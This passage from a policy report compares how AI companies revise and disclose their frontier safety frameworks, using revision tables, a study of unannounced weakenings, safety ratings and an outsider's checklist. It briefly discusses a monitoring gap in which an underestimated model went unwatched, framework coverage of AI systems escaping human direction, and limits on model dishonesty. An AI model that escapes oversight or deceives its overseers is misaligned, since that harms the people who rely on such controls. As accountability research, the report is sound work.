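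It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI was already slowing research because of the Hugging Face incident, and it gives both events as reasons for the pauses. The measures that applied only to Astra are better evidence of the threshold's effect, because OpenAI tied them directly to the Critical level. The size of that effect is still unclear, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before August 7 from which to measure the delay.

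Critics can reply that OpenAI wrote its rules for Critical models when it already had one. The framework had lacked the standard for 478 days when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, and the company had not published one in response to the December warning. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, similarly found that progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk across the industry, especially because risks now emerge during development.

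OpenAI can answer in part that safeguards specified years ahead may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic left its highest levels largely undefined for the same reason and later dropped them. The instruction to halt was meant to make it safe to leave the standard blank. But OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra while it worked out its security requirements for research. Even a poor draft standard from early 2026 would have given the company something to correct and outsiders something to compare with the controls OpenAI chose.

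The more favourable reading is right about the decision on Astra, and the critics are right about the safeguards and the text. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence for the critics, because no threshold would have caught it. OpenAI had matched its monitoring to its estimate of what each model could do, and the estimate was wrong. Its August rules are broader, covering all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but they won't require monitoring if OpenAI again underestimates a model and places it below that level. A rule based on what a model can access, such as code execution or an internal network, would not depend on estimating its capabilities correctly.

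## What the record across companies shows

OpenAI published enough dates for outsiders to reconstruct how it handled Astra. Most companies publish much less, so researchers studying the whole industry mainly compare documents. They can find out whether a company has a framework, when it last changed the text and what the changes did, but they have a much harder time telling whether its tests and safeguards are up to date.

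### Which companies have revised their frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of the twelve existing frameworks. Seven of the twelve first appeared between February 3 and 17, 2025, so the deadline had an effect.

Getting companies to revise what they published has been harder. All twelve promise to update their frameworks, but by September 2026 five had never published a second version. The table covers the companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last column shows how much the time horizon of the best models has grown since each company published its latest version, assuming the 131-day doubling time.

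| Company | First version | Latest version by September 2026 | Age on September 1, 2026 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | June 17, 2024 | July 7, 2026 | 56 days | 1.3 times |
| xAI | February 10, 2025 (draft) | June 30, 2026 | 63 days | 1.4 times |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 147 days | 2.2 times |
| Microsoft | February 8, 2025 | February 2026 | About 200 days | About 3 times |
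| Nvidia | February 17, 2025 | First version | 561 days | 19 times |
| Cohere | February 11, 2025 | First version | 567 days | 20 times |
| Amazon | February 9, 2025 | First version | 569 days | 20 times |
| G42 | February 6, 2025 | First version | 572 days | 21 times |
| Magic | July 2, 2024 | First version | 791 days | 66 times |
| Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | – | – | – |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | None by November 2025 | – | – | – |
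| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | – | – | – |

An old framework is most worrying at a company that builds models near the frontier, and some companies with old frameworks don't build such models. A company may also have reviewed its framework and found nothing to change, which it could easily show by publishing a dated note after each review.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework in November 2025.

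The companies that missed the deadline for publishing a framework included Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after it was due.

Mistral may still have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the EU Code of Practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the AI Office but don't always have to publish them. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Like Z.ai, they have signed Chinese industry commitments that include defining "realistic safety risk baselines" but are too general to check a particular decision against. Alibaba also has safety teams for its models and for the company as a whole. These companies may be doing useful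 safety work, but outsiders have no published rules to compare it with.

### Promises that companies missed, met or relaxed

xAI, which makes the Grok models, missed a deadline it had set itself. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) and promised an updated version within three months. The draft of February 20 made the update due by May 20, but xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, three months late.

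xAI released Grok 4 in July, while only the draft existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI released the model without a model card, the document that normally gives a model's test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results. The paper also reports that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in the draft, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the August version. xAI had limited the draft to future models "not currently in development", so Grok 4 may have been exempt, which would mean that none of xAI's published rules covered its flagship model at release.

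xAI has since revised its rules often. It published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) at the end of December, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and replaced it six months later. In the latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points, but it doesn't commit to them. It promises to review the text itself only "periodically".

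xAI's rules are newer than most companies' but harder to check. It has published five versions in 505 days, more than any company except Anthropic. Zhu found no changelog or announcement for any of the four revisions. The latest revision also replaced a numerical limit, under which xAI's models had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, with a criterion in words.

xAI made 44 changes in June 2026 that were material by Zhu's definition, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This is a good case for a regulator to examine under SB 53's rule on justifying material modifications. It doesn't establish that xAI broke the rule, because "material" may have a different meaning in the law than in Zhu's count.

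Companies have sometimes met deadlines set by law. Anthropic finished the first version of its separate legal framework on December 19, 2025, and xAI's new version followed on December 30, both before SB 53 took effect on January 1.

The law may also have encouraged Microsoft to review its rules less often. In its first framework, the company promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the legal minimum in California and the interval in the EU Code. Microsoft describes the edit in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and does not mention that the maximum interval doubled.

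Naver, a South Korean internet company, relaxed its testing schedule more openly. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch, and said in a press release that it was dropping the single performance-based criterion. The new rule fits how people use each system, but it sets no date or performance threshold for reassessment, so small improvements after launch could add up between assessments.

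Meta's April 2026 revision is a better example of a company extending its rules as risks change. Meta added loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, to a framework that had covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, along with tests of whether the model behaves that way. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, by far the most in any revision he studied. The revision date isn't enough to judge whether Meta made these additions in time, because that depends on when its models first posed the new risk.

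### How much a reader can learn from a changelog

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it, how firmly it binds the company, or what follows from a test result. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, he checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn of each change and its direction.

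For 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64%, the company did not announce what had changed. This figure includes 134 changes, like Microsoft's new review interval, where the company mentioned the subject but not what happened to it. If those count as announced, the share falls to 30%. Both figures measure what readers can learn, not whether a company meant to hide anything.

A long explanation of a policy update can still omit material changes. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy in about 14,000 words but didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes. A redline works better. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while its written summaries identified only three.

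A company's explanation of an update can mislead. When Google DeepMind announced its 2025 revision, it said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but one for AI research became less specific. The earlier version described progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave twice as fast as an example. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks are shrinking. With the new commitments included, fewer than half of all material changes weakened a commitment. But an addition isn't necessarily an improvement, since a new commitment may only describe something the company "may" do.

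Zhu's coding rules also raise the figure slightly, because he counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. For example, Meta used to rule out releasing a model at its "high" risk level, but now allows release if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, even under attack. The change permits releases that the old text forbade, but it also sets a demanding standard of proof. Without such mixed cases, the share of weakenings is 70%.

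Companies usually mentioned the area they had changed, leaving it out for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But they were less likely to make the direction of a change clear when it was a weakening. Readers could not tell the direction of 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Only Zhu checked the coding by hand. He used Claude models for the first pass and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, their codes often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Their rates of unannounced change on that sample were 52% and 55%, against his 58%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main finding doesn't depend on a few borderline cases. Zhu has published the texts and his codes, so companies can challenge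 individual entries.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table compares the overall grades with the institute's winter 2025 grades. The last column shows each company's grade for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
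|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's apparent fall may be due to rounding, since the institute also calls the same score a C+ in its text. Some of the other changes may have little to do with safety frameworks, because the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI failed to do for the first time since the first edition. None of the indicators measures how long a company takes to respond to a new AI capability.

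The raters can fall behind too. Their sheet for xAI listed the August 2025 framework, which the company had replaced five months earlier. Their sheet for Anthropic listed version 3.2, which was eight days out of date.

The survey is still useful because it contains the companies' own answers. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks. The institute lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing their frameworks, more than two years after each company first published one. Being unfinished isn't necessarily worse, since a company that keeps adding requirements will always have some left to implement.

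The institute sent out its survey on April 20, 2026. Until that month, Anthropic's weapons classifiers had not been running on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic's survey answer could still be accurate, because the company claimed only that most safeguards were working. But a survey can't reveal a failure that a company hasn't noticed or chooses not to mention.

The most direct evidence about timing comes from testing. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and no other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed each company's flagship model, also found that no company had run a human trial to measure how much that model could help people cause harm.

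Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded only the texts of the twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by learning from each other. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

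Companies scored poorly on several criteria that matter for keeping practices up to date. Nine of the twelve scored zero on plans for finding unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Seven scored 10% or less on accounting for improvements made after a model's main training, and six scored 10% or less on checking that safeguards still work.

A company's rank depends heavily on whether raters assess its written commitments or its wider safety practices. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which rates safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

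METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine companies with a stated testing schedule in both March and December 2025. By December, however, Meta had joined the list and xAI, which had replaced its draft in August, had dropped off. An industry total can therefore stay the same even when one company's policy becomes weaker.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 66%. The forum's guidance may have helped them, but the forum may also have attracted companies already inclined to keep such promises. Companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed two months later, although both groups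 had more than 15 months to act.

Performance also varied by type of promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights. The low security scores may partly reflect secrecy, since outsiders can test a watermark but companies don't disclose most of their security measures.

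### What outside checks have added

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were limited and that no standard external audit existed. Two companies have made firm commitments to regular outside review. G42 committed to yearly external audits of its compliance, so its first was due by about February 2026. Anthropic committed to an outside review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its reviewer could find that Anthropic had run a test late, but would not have to assess the quality of the test.

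METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments assess whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, which such an audit leaves out. In one case, METR did not find the conclusion adequately supported. A compliance checklist or a rating of Anthropic's policy would not have shown this. But a review of a written argument can't show whether a filter is running on every platform. Checking that requires access to the company's systems, which OpenAI began to allow in a limited way in November.

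The value of an outside check depends partly on who pays for it and whether the evaluator can publish the results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read guaranteed that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference.

### How an outsider can judge one company

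1. **Find the rules in force and save a copy.** Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta did this with an edit that removed models merely matching the frontier from the framework's scope.
2. **Look up the company's own review deadline** and whether it has passed. If the company has published nothing since, ask whether it carried out the review.
3. **Check the dates for its newest major model.** The company should have published test results by the release date, and should say whether staff used the model before those tests.
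4. **Check whether the tests can still detect a problem.** For each risk, look for at least one test that the newest model has not saturated.
5. **Compare the last two versions of the rules.** Start with the thresholds, the testing schedule and what the company must do after a bad result, then see whether the changelog mentions each loosening.
6. **Find out who has checked the safeguards**, what access they had, who paid them and whether they could publish freely.
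7. **Look for failures the company has admitted.** Near misses rarely become public, so a company that reports none may simply not be looking for them or not be disclosing them.

The third and fourth checks matter most because a company that fails them is behind, even if it revised its rules recently. A company that fails only the second may just be late with its paperwork. The fifth is worth the effort because, as Microsoft shows, a company can meet every deadline after doubling the time it gives itself.
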